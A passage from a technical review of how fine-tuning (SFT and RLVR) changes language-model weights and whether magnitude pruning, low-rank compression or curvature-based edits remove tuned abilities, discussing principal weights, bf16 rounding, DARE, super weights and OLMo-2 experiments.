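| Qwen3-30B-A3B | RLVR | 91.7% |

RLVR left 36–92% of weights unchanged across the models examined. The two fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B-Base give the fairest comparison with SFT, because they started from the same weights and reached similar performance in mathematics. Other comparisons may partly reflect how long each model was trained. The lowest RLVR figures, 36% and 38%, come from a project that trained for an unusually long time, and *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also found that the unchanged share falls as reinforcement learning continues.

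An earlier study, *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), reported that reinforcement learning changes only 5–30% of weights. Zhu and colleagues criticise it for ignoring any change below a fixed threshold of 0.00001. This rule misses changes to the very smallest weights, such as a doubling from 0.000001 to 0.000002.

Zhu and colleagues also found that RLVR had changed the smallest weights in each matrix more often than chance would predict, and another group, called principal weights, less often than chance.

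### Principal weights

*LIFT the Veil for the Truth* (Liu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the idea of principal weights. The method first compresses a weight matrix $W$ into a low-rank matrix $W^{(k)}$, which keeps only the $k$ strongest patterns in $W$. The principal weights are the entries of $W$ at the positions where $|W^{(k)}_{ij}|$ is largest, for instance the top 5%. The method uses $W^{(k)}$ only to choose these positions, and the model keeps its original matrix $W$.

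A principal weight can be small. If the strong patterns contribute 0.040 to a weight and the weak ones contribute −0.039, the weight is 0.001. It counts as principal because of the 0.040 contribution, but magnitude pruning would probably remove it.

Liu and colleagues tested how much principal weights matter by adding random noise of a fixed size to them and, for comparison, to weights chosen by other rules. In LLaMA-2-7B, noise on principal weights greatly raised perplexity. Given the prompt "Madrid is located in the country of", the model's probability for "Spain" eventually fell to zero. In a version tuned on mathematics, average accuracy on seven arithmetic tests also fell to zero. The same noise on the other weights had little effect. Zhu and colleagues therefore use principal weights to approximate, with little computation, where the loss has high curvature.

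### Training only some of the weights

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the location of changes matters by running RLVR several times on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. In each run, they let a different set of weights change and froze the rest. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on four mathematics tests. The shares exclude the layers that convert tokens to numbers and back.

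| Weights free to change | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Low-magnitude | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Non-principal or low-magnitude | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

After 500 steps, updating only the non-principal and low-magnitude weights, which the paper describes as roughly 70% of parameters, came within 0.2 points of full training. The model's predictions also drifted from the starting model's at nearly the same pace as in full training, but more slowly when only principal weights could change.

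The random set is an important control because it shows what training 74% of the weights achieves without choosing them carefully. It ended 1.5 points lower, but almost all of that gap comes from the 2024 AIME, where it scored 34.7% against 40.3%. On the other three tests, the two versions were within 0.4 points. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems. The researchers averaged 64 attempts at each, which reduces random variation between answers but not between training runs.

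The shares in the table also show that "principal" and "large" are only loosely related. The combined set can make up 74% of the weights only if about 24% of all weights are both principal and low-magnitude, so nearly half of the principal weights were in the low-magnitude group. That group covers more than half of the weights here, whereas the dispute over pruning is mainly about the smallest 10–30%.

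Other experiments show that a model can learn through different sets of weights. Liu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train only the top 5% of principal weights in LLaMA-2-7B. The model averaged 73.7% on seven arithmetic tests, compared with 72.8% when all weights could change. In *Pay Attention to Small Weights*, Zhou, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) trained only the smaller weights of OPT-1.3B. That model averaged 87.9 on seven language tasks, compared with 87.1 after full fine-tuning. So good results from training one set of weights don't show that unrestricted training would have stored the new ability there.

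Frozen weights also keep their pre-trained values, so these experiments can't show what the model would lose if someone set those weights to zero.

### What rounding can explain

Much of the overlap between RLVR's changes and small weights may come from how computers store numbers. Most current models use bf16, a 16-bit format with 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next. The gaps between neighbouring values therefore grow with the size of the weight.

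Near 0.001, the gap between available values is $2^{-17}$, or about 0.0000076, so adding 0.00001 to a weight of 0.001 moves it to the next available value. Just above 0.5, the gap is $2^{-8}$, or about 0.0039. Because of rounding, an increase must exceed half that gap to change the stored value, so adding 0.00001 to a weight of 0.5 leaves it unchanged.

Training software usually also keeps a more precise 32-bit copy, in which small updates can add up. But if each step added 0.00001, the weight of 0.5 would need 196 steps in the same direction before its bf16 value changed. *AuroraRL* reports single-step updates at least ten times smaller than 0.00001.

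Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured weight changes in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. About 99% of the bf16 weights stayed the same from one training step to the next, although about 99% of all weights had a nonzero gradient. An update has to exceed roughly $|w|/256$ to change a bf16 weight $w$. They predicted from this rule and the sizes of the weights alone that 95–98% of weights would not change in a given step.

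*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the bf16 and 32-bit copies of the weights while training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. At each step, 0.6% of the bf16 weights changed, compared with 99.5% of the 32-bit weights. In fp16, another 16-bit format whose possible values are closer together at these magnitudes, 2.4% changed. The share of weights that training appears to change therefore depends on the format.

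These are changes per step. Zhu and colleagues compared models before and after a full run, but the same logic applies to the total change. Suppose that the total update from a run would increase the size of every weight by 0.00001. In bf16, the change would register only on weights smaller than about 0.0039. If the weights were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, about 15% would change, all of them small, even though the update was the same size for every weight.

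Rounding could also explain some of the other evidence. Zhu and colleagues found that RLVR avoided principal weights even more clearly once they excluded the principal weights that were also small. But that leaves mostly larger weights, where rounding hides more changes. In another experiment, they rotated parts of a model's matrices, which changed the individual weights but not the model's output. In the rotated layers, the positions of the weights changed by training no longer matched those from an ordinary run, but in the other layers they still did. They take this as proof that the model's structure steers the updates. But the rotation also moves the small weights to new positions, so rounding would produce the same result.

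Running the model in bf16 during training might even have influenced the experiment with frozen weights, because changes to small weights then affect the output sooner than changes to large ones. Based on the shares in the table above, about 69% of non-principal weights were low-magnitude, compared with 48% of principal ones. This difference alone could have made the non-principal set easier to train.

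Zhu and colleagues disagree that rounding is the main cause. They argue that it only amplifies a real preference for certain weights, because training uses 32-bit arithmetic. But the 32-bit copy of the weights changes the stored model only where updates add up to more than the rounding threshold. They also report that most of the apparent sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate, as would be expected if rounding had hidden small updates.

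Fine-tuning may still preferentially change small weights. Zhou and colleagues found that the largest gradients tend to fall on small weights when BERT learns a language task, and rounding of stored weights is unlikely to explain this. However, the usual training algorithm, Adam, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a larger gradient may not produce a larger change. Comparing 32-bit weights from before and after a full RLVR run would show how much of the overlap remains without rounding.

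Even if rounding explains the whole overlap, the overlap could matter for pruning. A model released in bf16 contains only the changes that survived rounding, and magnitude pruning would delete a disproportionate number of them. But the number of changes is a poor measure of their effect. The smallest possible increase to a weight of 0.5 is about 500 times that for a weight of 0.001, so a few changes to large weights could have more effect than many changes to small ones.

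### Dropping most of the changes

Models tuned with SFT can lose most of their changes and keep the new ability. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, subtracted the pre-trained weights from the tuned ones to isolate the changes, dropped a random share $p$ of them and enlarged the rest to compensate:

$$\hat\delta = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p \\[2pt] \dfrac{\delta}{1-p} & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}$$

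DARE, short for "drop and rescale", removes some of the changes that fine-tuning made to a model's weights, rescales the rest, and adds them back to the pre-trained weights. With 90% of the changes removed, tuned models performed almost as well as before on mathematics and programming. WizardMath-70B, a model tuned for mathematics, still did well with 99% removed, but the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions did not.

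Rescaling keeps the average contribution of the changes the same, but individual outputs still vary with which changes survive. If $n$ changes contribute equally and in the same direction, the typical error, as a fraction of their total contribution, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{(1-p)\,n}}$$

For 4,096 changes, this error is about 5% at $p = 0.9$ and 16% at $p = 0.99$. If the contributions instead had random signs and mostly cancelled out, the error at $p = 0.9$ would be about three times their typical total. DARE can therefore work because many changes contribute in the same direction, or because the error is small compared with the output of the pre-trained weights.

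Yu and colleagues also tried removing the smallest changes that fine-tuning made to the weights, without rescaling the remaining changes. DARE, which removes changes at random and rescales the rest, did better in most cases, especially when they removed a large share. Together, the small changes evidently contribute something. This result is not evidence about small weights, because a weight of any size can have a small change.

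DARE can fail when weight changes are large. Most SFT changes in the models that Yu and colleagues tested were smaller than 0.002. They also tried DARE on WizardCoder-Python-13B, measuring its changes from Llama-2-13B. Those changes included the effects of extra training on 500 billion tokens of mostly code, and many exceeded 0.01. Dropping 10% of the changes reduced the model's HumanEval score from 63.4% to zero.

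Later work mostly refined the method. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) uses the same averaging argument to explain why the loss barely changes, and finds that rescaling gives lower losses than not rescaling. *DARE the Extreme* (2024) traces failures to very high drop rates and to changes that are large or vary widely relative to their inputs. At a drop rate of 99%, DARE multiplies each surviving change by 100, and a smaller factor greatly improved BERT's results.

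An ability that can survive the random loss of 90% of its fine-tuning changes may also survive losing the changes on the smallest tenth or third of the weights. This argument applies only to SFT, since Yu and colleagues did not test RLVR models. It also addresses only the loss of fine-tuning changes. Magnitude pruning deletes pre-trained values too, which DARE leaves in place, and unlike DARE, it does not rescale the changes that remain.

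### Does pruning remove tuned abilities first?

In the same paper, Yu and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test. They applied their method to the tuned weights, so that dropping a weight deleted its pre-trained value as well as the change made by fine-tuning. The table shows the results of dropping a random 10% of the weights.

| Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-13B | AlpacaEval (instruction following) | 67.2 | 8.6 |
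| WizardMath-13B | GSM8K | 64.2 | 0.4 |
| WizardCoder-Python-13B | HumanEval | 63.4 | 0.0 |

They conclude that SFT unlocks abilities that the pre-trained model already has. The result is consistent with that, but also with SFT adding a new ability that depends on an intact model. They did not measure general ability after dropping the weights, so the tuned skills may have failed along with everything else. This is likely, because the squares of a random 10% of normally distributed weights add up to as much as the squares of the smallest 55%.

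Yu and colleagues report similar results with magnitude pruning but give no figures for these models. A collapse at 10% would be surprising, since other studies removed much larger shares of the smallest weights from LLaMA models with little harm. Without the figures, it is hard to tell whether the difference comes from the models, the tests or the pruning method.

Removing a few weights need not harm a model's general ability. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* set 1,000 weights in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to zero to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Accuracy fell only from 85.0% to 84.4% on BoolQ and from 74.2% to 73.4% on HellaSwag. Removing random weights of matching size also left general ability almost unchanged. The researchers chose the 1,000 weights for their link to sycophancy, so the test doesn't show that small weights hold tuned behaviour.

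Evidence from other kinds of damage is mixed. In Martra's experiments, removing neurons harmed instruction following except where it was already poor. Models also differ in how well refusals learned in safety training withstand damage.

No published experiment seems to show magnitude pruning removing a tuned ability while leaving general ability intact. Nor has anyone shown that the location of RLVR's changes predicts which abilities a model will lose when pruned. Zhu and colleagues never pruned the models they studied, so their results make it reasonable to test whether RLVR abilities are unusually fragile but don't show that these abilities are.

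Such a test would need to separate the ability that fine-tuning added from the ability that was already there. If $\mathcal{E}(s)$ is a model's accuracy after magnitude pruning to sparsity $s$, the share of the gain that survives is

$$G(s) = \frac{\mathcal{E}_{\text{tuned}}(s) - \mathcal{E}_{\text{base}}(s)}{\mathcal{E}_{\text{tuned}}(0) - \mathcal{E}_{\text{base}}(0)}$$

Suppose that fine-tuning raises accuracy from 30% to 60%, and that after pruning the original and fine-tuned models score 25% and 45%. The gain has shrunk from 30 points to 20, so two thirds of it survives. Comparing that loss with the loss on general tests could mislead, because the tuned task is often harder and might fail first for that reason alone. Comparing the SFT and RLVR versions of Qwen3-14B-Base would avoid this problem, because they perform similarly in mathematics. If small weights matter more to abilities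 learned through RLVR, the RLVR version should lose more of its gain at the same sparsity.

A further test could restore the smallest 30% of weights to their pre-trained values in one copy of the RLVR-trained model. In a second copy, researchers would undo changes of the same total squared size on larger weights. If the first copy lost much more of the ability that RLVR added, the changes to small weights would matter more than their size alone explains.

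## Weight size as a measure of functional importance

Magnitude pruning uses a weight's size to estimate its functional importance, which is how much removing the weight harms a specified ability. Size can be a very poor guide to importance, and a short calculation shows why.

### The cost of removing one weight

LeCun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), defined a weight's saliency as the increase in loss that follows its removal. They estimated it with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its slope and curvature there. If $\delta_q$ is the change to weight $q$, the loss changes by about

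$$\Delta L \approx \sum_q g_q\,\delta_q + \frac{1}{2}\sum_q\sum_r H_{qr}\,\delta_q\,\delta_r$$

Here $g_q$ is the slope of the loss as weight $q$ moves, and $H_{qr}$ is the rate at which that slope changes as weight $r$ moves. Setting a single weight $w_q$ to zero means $\delta_q = -w_q$, with every other change zero, so

$$\Delta L_q \approx -g_q w_q + \frac{1}{2} H_{qq}\, w_q^2$$

At the end of training, the average slope should be close to zero, because otherwise a small change to the weight would still lower the loss. The estimated change in loss from removing the weight is then half the curvature times the squared weight.

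Removing a weight of 0.02 with a curvature of 500 raises the loss by $\frac{1}{2} \times 500 \times 0.0004 = 0.1$. Removing a weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 0.2 raises it by only 0.025. Magnitude pruning would remove the first weight and keep the second, although losing the first raises the loss four times as much. Size still matters a lot, since the increase in loss depends on its square. A weight 25 times smaller than another needs 625 times the curvature to matter equally.

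The approximation is reliable only for small changes, and deleting a weight is not always one. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) scores weights by $-g_q w_q$, the slope term that the usual derivation drops, calculated on test examples, where the slope need not be zero. A high score predicts that removing the weight will raise the loss, and a strongly negative score predicts that it will lower the loss.

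Removing the weights with the highest or lowest scores severely damaged the models. In Llama-3.2-3B, zeroing about 1,500 weights, one in two million, brought results close to zero on most of the four tests of programming, arithmetic and common sense. The slope evidently identifies sensitive weights, but it gives the wrong direction of effect for those with negative scores, so the terms it ignores must outweigh it there.

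Removing the same number of weights chosen by size alone, or by gradient alone, did much less harm. After losing 8,000 weights chosen by the combined score, a Qwen model asked how four children should split \$20 got stuck repeating a child's name. It still answered correctly when the weights were chosen by size or gradient alone. Datta and colleagues do not report how large the critical weights are, so the result doesn't show that any of them are small.

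### What magnitude and Wanda leave out

For a weight $W_{ij}$ that connects input $j$ to output $i$, the curvature is roughly a product of two averages:

$$H_{ij,ij} \approx \overline{g_i^2}\;\overline{x_j^2}$$

Removing the weight $W_{ij}$ increases the loss by about $\frac{1}{2} W_{ij}^2\,\overline{g_i^2}\,\overline{x_j^2}$, where $g_i$ is the rate at which the loss changes with output $i$, and $x_j$ is the input. This approximation treats $g_i$ and $x_j$ as independent.

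Magnitude pruning uses only the first factor, $W_{ij}^2$. Wanda also accounts for $\overline{x_j^2}$, because its squared score is $W_{ij}^2$ times the summed squares of the input. It leaves out how much the loss depends on the output. This omission doesn't affect the order of the weights within a ranking, because Wanda ranks each weight only against others that feed the same output, and the missing factor is the same for all of them. However, Wanda removes the same share of weights from an output that barely affects the loss as from one that affects it strongly.

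Xiong, Liu and colleagues object in *D2Prune* that Wanda measures the size of a weight's output instead of the error from pruning it. For one weight with fixed inputs, these are the same, because pruning the weight removes exactly its output from the sum. The objection is stronger when many weights are pruned at once.

Suppose that 100 weights of 0.01 feed the same output and that all their inputs equal 1. Removing any one weight changes the output by 0.01, a squared error of 0.0001, so the 100 individual errors sum to 0.01. Removing all 100 together changes the output by 1, a squared error of 1, which is 100 times that sum. If half the weights were negative, the changes would cancel and the output would stay the same. The weights' magnitude and Wanda scores are identical in both cases. The difference comes from interactions between weights, which depend on the off-diagonal terms $H_{qr}$,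 a measure of how inputs move together.

Correlations also let the remaining weights compensate for a missing one. Hassibi, Stork and Wolff's Optimal Brain Surgeon method (1993) removes weight $q$ and finds the adjustment to the others that minimises the damage. As Xiong and colleagues set out, this means minimising $\frac{1}{2}\delta^{\top} H \delta$ subject to $\delta_q = -w_q$. The solution and its cost are

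$$\delta = -\frac{w_q}{(H^{-1})_{qq}}\,(H^{-1})_{:,q}, \qquad \Delta L_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,(H^{-1})_{qq}}$$

When two inputs have equal size and a correlation of $r$, adjusting the remaining weight reduces the error from removing the other to $1 - r^2$ times its unadjusted value. At a correlation of 0.9, the adjustment removes 81% of the error. A large weight can therefore be easy to replace, while a small one whose input resembles no other may be irreplaceable.

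SparseGPT applies this formula within each layer. It accounts for correlated inputs, but it minimises the error in the layer's own output, so it too leaves out how much the final loss depends on that output.

### Small weights in a strong pattern

The 100 weights in the example matter because they work in the same direction, and the same can happen across a whole matrix. The strengths $\sigma_i$ in the earlier formula for low-rank compression are the matrix's singular values. Each measures how strongly the matrix amplifies inputs that fit one pattern.

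Many small weights can together form a stronger pattern than one large weight. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in which every entry is 0.01 has one nonzero singular value, $0.01 \times 4{,}096 \approx 41$. A matrix of the same size with a single entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere has a singular value of 1. In the sum of the two matrices, the largest weight would come mostly from the weaker pattern, and magnitude pruning would keep that weight while deleting the small weights that make up the stronger pattern.

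This depends on the signs of the weights. If each entry were randomly 0.01 or −0.01, the largest singular value would be only about 1.3, even though every weight would have the same magnitude as before.

Real matrices have weights of many sizes, which makes shared patterns harder to delete than the example suggests. If 0.001 is added to every weight in a matrix of normally distributed weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, the addition is too small to notice in any single weight, but its singular value is about 4.1, compared with about 2.6 for the strongest random pattern. Pruning the smallest 30% of these weights would remove only about 1.5% of the added pattern, the same as their share of the total squared size, because most of the pattern is in weights that are larger for other reasons. So even though small contributions can add up, this does not by itself mean that magnitude pruning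 destroys them.

Several studies of "small" parts of a model concern something other than small weights.

| What is small | What it describes | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | One weight | The matrix |
| Singular value | The strength of a pattern across a matrix | The matrix |
| Curvature along a direction | How sharply the average loss rises as weights move that way | The model and the text |
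| Variance along a direction | How much a layer's inputs vary that way | Earlier layers and the text |

Principal weights are the entries to which the strongest patterns contribute most, and some of them have very small magnitudes. A pattern with a large singular value can have low curvature if the inputs that fit it rarely occur.

### Removing weak patterns

The evidence on small singular values conflicts. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) sorted the singular values of each matrix into ten equal groups by size, then removed one group at a time from all matrices of a given type. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, removing the largest tenth raised perplexity the most. But in the feed-forward matrices, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing groups from the middle.

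They explain this by comparing trained matrices with random ones. If an $m \times n$ matrix has random entries with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $n$ is the larger dimension, nearly all its singular values fall between

$$\sigma(\sqrt{n} - \sqrt{m}) \quad \text{and} \quad \sigma(\sqrt{n} + \sqrt{m})$$

For a 768 by 3,072 feed-forward matrix in BERT, the range is about 28 to 83 times $\sigma$. A singular value below this range suggests that training has weakened a pattern, which can be as informative as strengthening one. In a square matrix, the range starts at zero, so no singular value can fall below it.

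Staats and colleagues also split the variation in each layer's inputs into independent directions. Patterns outside the random range tended to line up with one of these directions, while patterns inside it mostly did not. In Pythia's feed-forward matrices, the weakest patterns lined up this way only late in pre-training. Staats and colleagues suggest that the model may learn more sophisticated concepts at that stage, but did not test which abilities the patterns support.

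In their second experiment, Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning made almost no difference to final accuracy, but removing them afterwards lowered it sharply. They conclude that fine-tuning works mainly through small singular values, and warn that pruning an aligned model could undo its alignment.

Recovery could also explain the result, because the model in the first case trained after the damage and could repair it, while the model in the second case could not. A short round of further training for the second model, or removing the weak patterns from the fine-tuning changes alone, could have distinguished the explanations. The experiments also did not test any behaviour learned in safety training, so the warning about alignment is a conjecture.

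In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) found that removing weak patterns could improve a model's factual answers. Their method replaces one matrix in one layer with a low-rank version. On CounterFact, a set of factual prompts, the best single replacement raised the accuracy of the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J from 13.1% to 24.0%. Combining replacements in several layers raised it to 29.2%. Perplexity on GPT-J's training data rose slightly, from 4.8 to 4.9 or 5.0 depending on the type of matrix.

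The largest gains came on facts that rarely appear in the training data, the opposite of what we would expect if weak patterns stored rare facts. The original model had answered many of the questions that the edit corrected with a common word such as "the" or "of". When Sharma and colleagues kept only the weak patterns, the model gave either common words or wrong answers of the right kind, such as another language. They propose that the weak patterns add noise that drowns out a fact stored in the strong ones.

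Part of the gain may come from the form of the answers. The test counts only the next token, so a model that would write "the" before the right name scores zero. An edit that makes common words less likely would raise the score even if the model knew no more than before.

The improvement also depended on which part of the model was edited. Sharma and colleagues searched for the best layer, matrix type and degree of compression on a fifth of the data, then tested on the rest. Replacing feed-forward matrices in early layers hurt performance, and gains appeared only in later layers. In Llama-2-7B, the best edit raised CounterFact accuracy from 35.6% to 37.6%. GPT-J did not improve on HotPotQA, which requires longer answers.

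Staats and colleagues argue that their results differ from those of Sharma and colleagues because the latter tested models without fine-tuning. But the two studies also differ in how much they removed. Sharma and colleagues edited a matrix chosen because the edit helped, while Staats and colleagues edited every matrix of a type, or nearly the whole model.

Cutting weak patterns throughout a model can severely reduce recall. *Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection* (2025) includes results for Llama-2-7B compressed at a uniform rate to 90% of its parameters. Accuracy fell from 26.0% to 3.4% on NQOpen, a closed-book test, and from 78.1% to 67.7% on PIQA, which tests everyday physical problems. The cut is larger than the 10% saving suggests, because storing a square matrix as two thin ones saves space only if more than half of its patterns are removed. A 10%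 saving requires removing 55% of them.

Compression also badly damaged abilities other than recalling facts from memory, with MMLU falling from 41.3% to 26.3%, almost to chance. When the method instead learned how much to compress each matrix, NQOpen recovered to 22.1% and PIQA returned to its original 78.1%. The total size was the same in both cases, so most of the lost recall depended on which patterns were removed.

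Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Beyond Variance*, compressed activations, the numbers that pass between layers, so their experiment concerns low-variance directions, not small singular values of the weights. Keeping only the highest-variance half of the directions raised Mistral-7B's perplexity from 5.24 to 6.12 and lowered its accuracy on LAMA, a fill-in-the-blank test of facts, from 54.1% to 42.8%.

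They then chose directions with a score that also includes the gradient, and accuracy on LAMA recovered to 50.4%. A direction in which inputs vary little can evidently matter if the loss is sensitive to it. Shihab and colleagues conclude that compression by variance discards facts in particular. Their results only partly support this, because the score on a collection of reasoning tasks fell by 17%, not much less than the 21% drop on LAMA.

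### Super weights

A few large weights matter more than thousands of others of similar size. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that removing a single weight from an early feed-forward layer of LLaMA-7B makes the model write gibberish. This "super weight" is unusually large but not the largest in the model. Removing it did more damage than removing the 7,000 largest other weights.

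| Weights removed | WikiText perplexity | Average accuracy on seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.67 | 70.1% |
| The super weight | 1,211 | 35.1% |
| The 7,000 largest others | 6.08 | 69.2% |

Guessing would score about 29% on these tests, so the model without its super weight kept about a sixth of its margin over chance.

Yu and colleagues found that the weight multiplies an already large input to produce an enormous activation. This activation then passes through the rest of the model at the same position and with almost the same size, whatever the prompt. Removing the weight shrinks the activation by 75%. Restoring the activation by hand recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways.

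Without it, the model strongly favours common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top prediction is "the", at 9.0%.

The second-order formula fits this case well. The super weight is large, its input is large and the loss depends heavily on its output, whereas the other 7,000 weights are only known to be large. Yu and colleagues find super weights by running one prompt through the model once and looking for spikes in a layer's inputs and outputs. They found between one and six in each model they list.

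Subramanian and colleagues showed in July 2026 that the effect of removing weights depends on how they are chosen. They removed one weight from Mistral-7B and three from Llama-3-8B, using published positions. Both models fell to chance on ARC-Easy, and their perplexity became too large to calculate. In the five models where they found no effect, they had instead removed two of the largest weights. One of those models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, has larger top weights than OLMo-1B, which collapses when its two super weights are removed.

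Subramanian and colleagues conclude from this that super weights are not universal, but their experiment shows only that searching by size alone did not find them. One of the five unaffected models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is a close relative of the Llama-3-8B model that collapsed. Searching for activation spikes might therefore well reveal super weights there too.

The weights that do the most damage when removed are also not necessarily the most useful to train. Subramanian and colleagues trained only 4,096 weights they had identified as super weights in OLMo-1B, and the model's accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 60.7% to 26.3%. Training an equal number of randomly chosen weights in the same type of matrix raised accuracy to 64.2%. The random control used a single seed, but the gap is large. A model may depend on a weight's current value but be unable to learn much by changing it.

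Super weights are a clear case in which size is a poor measure of a weight's importance, off by orders of magnitude. They don't support the view that small weights hold special knowledge, however, because they are large and removing them damages nearly everything the model does.

### Low-curvature components in OLMo-2

The study closest to the junk DNA hypothesis is *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, by Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025). They removed directions in which the average loss is nearly flat, aiming to separate verbatim memory from general ability in OLMo-2 7B, a model whose training data is public.

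They could not calculate the curvature exactly. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 17 million weights, so its full table of curvatures would have 281 trillion entries. They used an approximation known as K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which replaces that table with two much smaller ones:

$$F \approx G \otimes A, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[g g^{\top}], \quad A = \mathbb{E}[x x^{\top}]$$

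$A$ is a table of how a layer's inputs vary together, and $G$ is the same kind of table for the gradients at its outputs. The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one table by every entry of the other. The diagonal of this product is the earlier formula for a single weight's curvature, $\overline{g_i^2}\,\overline{x_j^2}$. Merullo and colleagues computed both tables from about 20 million tokens of text similar to the model's training data.

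Each table has its own set of natural directions, called eigenvectors, along which its entries vary independently. If $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ are the strengths of these directions in $G$ and $A$, the pair $(i,j)$ has a curvature of $\lambda_i\mu_j$. The researchers rewrote each weight matrix in terms of the pairs:

$$C = U_G^{\top}\, W\, U_A$$

The columns of $U_G$ and $U_A$ are the eigenvectors, and $C_{ij}$ is the amount of each pair in the matrix. Starting with the highest curvature, they kept pairs until these accounted for 60% of the total curvature. They then set the remaining $C_{ij}$ to zero and converted the result back into an ordinary matrix. They did this to two of the three feed-forward matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25, and left the rest of the model unchanged.

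The edit is very different from magnitude pruning. A low-curvature component spreads across a whole matrix, so removing it changes both large and small weights and does not necessarily set any of them to zero. The edit also differs from removing the components with the lowest second-order estimate of the increase in loss, $\frac{1}{2}\lambda_i\mu_j C_{ij}^2$. The researchers ranked components by curvature alone, so some of those they removed may have been large.

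The table shows results before and after the edit. The first two rows give the share of memorised passages that the model reproduced exactly, and the others give accuracy.

| Test | What it mainly requires | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from the training data | Verbatim memory | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3% |
| Historical quotations | Verbatim memory | 99.9% | 16.1% | 16% |
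| Multistep arithmetic | Calculation | 29.2% | 11.6% | 40% |
| GSM8K | Calculation | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| PopQA | Facts from memory | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% |
| TriviaQA, closed-book | Facts from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| TriviaQA, open-book | Reading | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| BoolQ | Reading | 86.3% | 85.4% | 99% |
| Boolean expressions | Logic | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |
| Logical deduction, three objects | Logic | 56.4% | 60.8% | 108% |

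The PopQA scores are far above the 26% that Wu and colleagues found for Llama-3.1, so the two studies must have selected or scored the questions differently. The gains in logic are only four or five points on small tests and may be due to chance, but the contrast between logic and arithmetic is too large to be explained that way.

Difficulty does not explain the order well. Before the edit, the model was better at GSM8K than at three-object deduction, yet the edit hurt only its GSM8K performance. Within MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, accuracy in mathematics fell from 23.4% to 15.8% while accuracy in computer science stayed at 26%. In one GSM8K answer, the edited model correctly worked out that three towns had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Its reasoning matched the original model's word for word up to the final sum.

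These results resemble those of Jang and colleagues, who found that gradual pruning hurt Qwen3-8B-Base's arithmetic more than its recall. They also agree with Jin and colleagues' finding that models lose recall before reading. One possible reason, based on the edit to OLMo-2, is that arithmetic and recall rely on directions that most text hardly uses.

Merullo and colleagues tested that idea by measuring how strongly different kinds of text activated each group of directions. At layer 22, memorised passages activated the half with the lowest curvature 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the tenth with the highest curvature 26% more strongly. In the edited layers, simple arithmetic activated the directions more like memorised passages did, and open-book questions more like ordinary text did, which broadly matched the damage from the edits.

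The same paper tests a second method, BalancedSubnet, which serves as a partial control. It learns which individual feed-forward weights to remove so that a model forgets a given set of passages. BalancedSubnet raised OLMo-2's perplexity from 19.0 to 23.6, slightly more than the curvature edit, which raised it to 22.8. Yet the model kept 90% of its GSM8K score and 98% of its closed-book TriviaQA score. It lost more than the curvature-edited model on some language tasks, such as judging the order of adjectives. So an edit can raise perplexity this much without doing as much damage to arithmetic and recall as the curvature edit did. The comparison is imperfect, because BalancedSubnet often made the model repeat a nonsense word when it recognised a memorised passage, and such failures could account for much of the rise in perplexity.

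Curvature may not have been the right thing to measure. Removing small singular values from a single layer suppressed memorised passages about as well as the curvature edit, with almost the same perplexity. The paper does not report how that version performed on arithmetic, facts or logic. If it showed the same split across those tasks, the cause might be weak patterns in late feed-forward layers, whatever their curvature.

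Merullo and colleagues say they can't fully explain why some tasks depend on flat directions. These directions might hold memorised sums or a precise calculation procedure that the model seldom uses. They also expect that further training could bring back some of the suppressed passages. The benchmark results come from one model and one set of layers, and the researchers chose the layers for how well the edit suppressed memorised text.

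### Rarely used weights and average scores

Earlier research had associated memorisation with high curvature, but Merullo and colleagues found it in directions of low curvature. Both findings can be true, because curvature on one example is different from curvature averaged over many. A memorised passage may depend on an exact combination of weights, so that its loss rises sharply if those weights change. Other passages depend on other combinations, so the average dilutes each direction's curvature with all the text that doesn't use that direction. Merullo and colleagues say instead that the individual directions largely cancel in the average, but the terms of the curvature approximation are squares and can't cancel.

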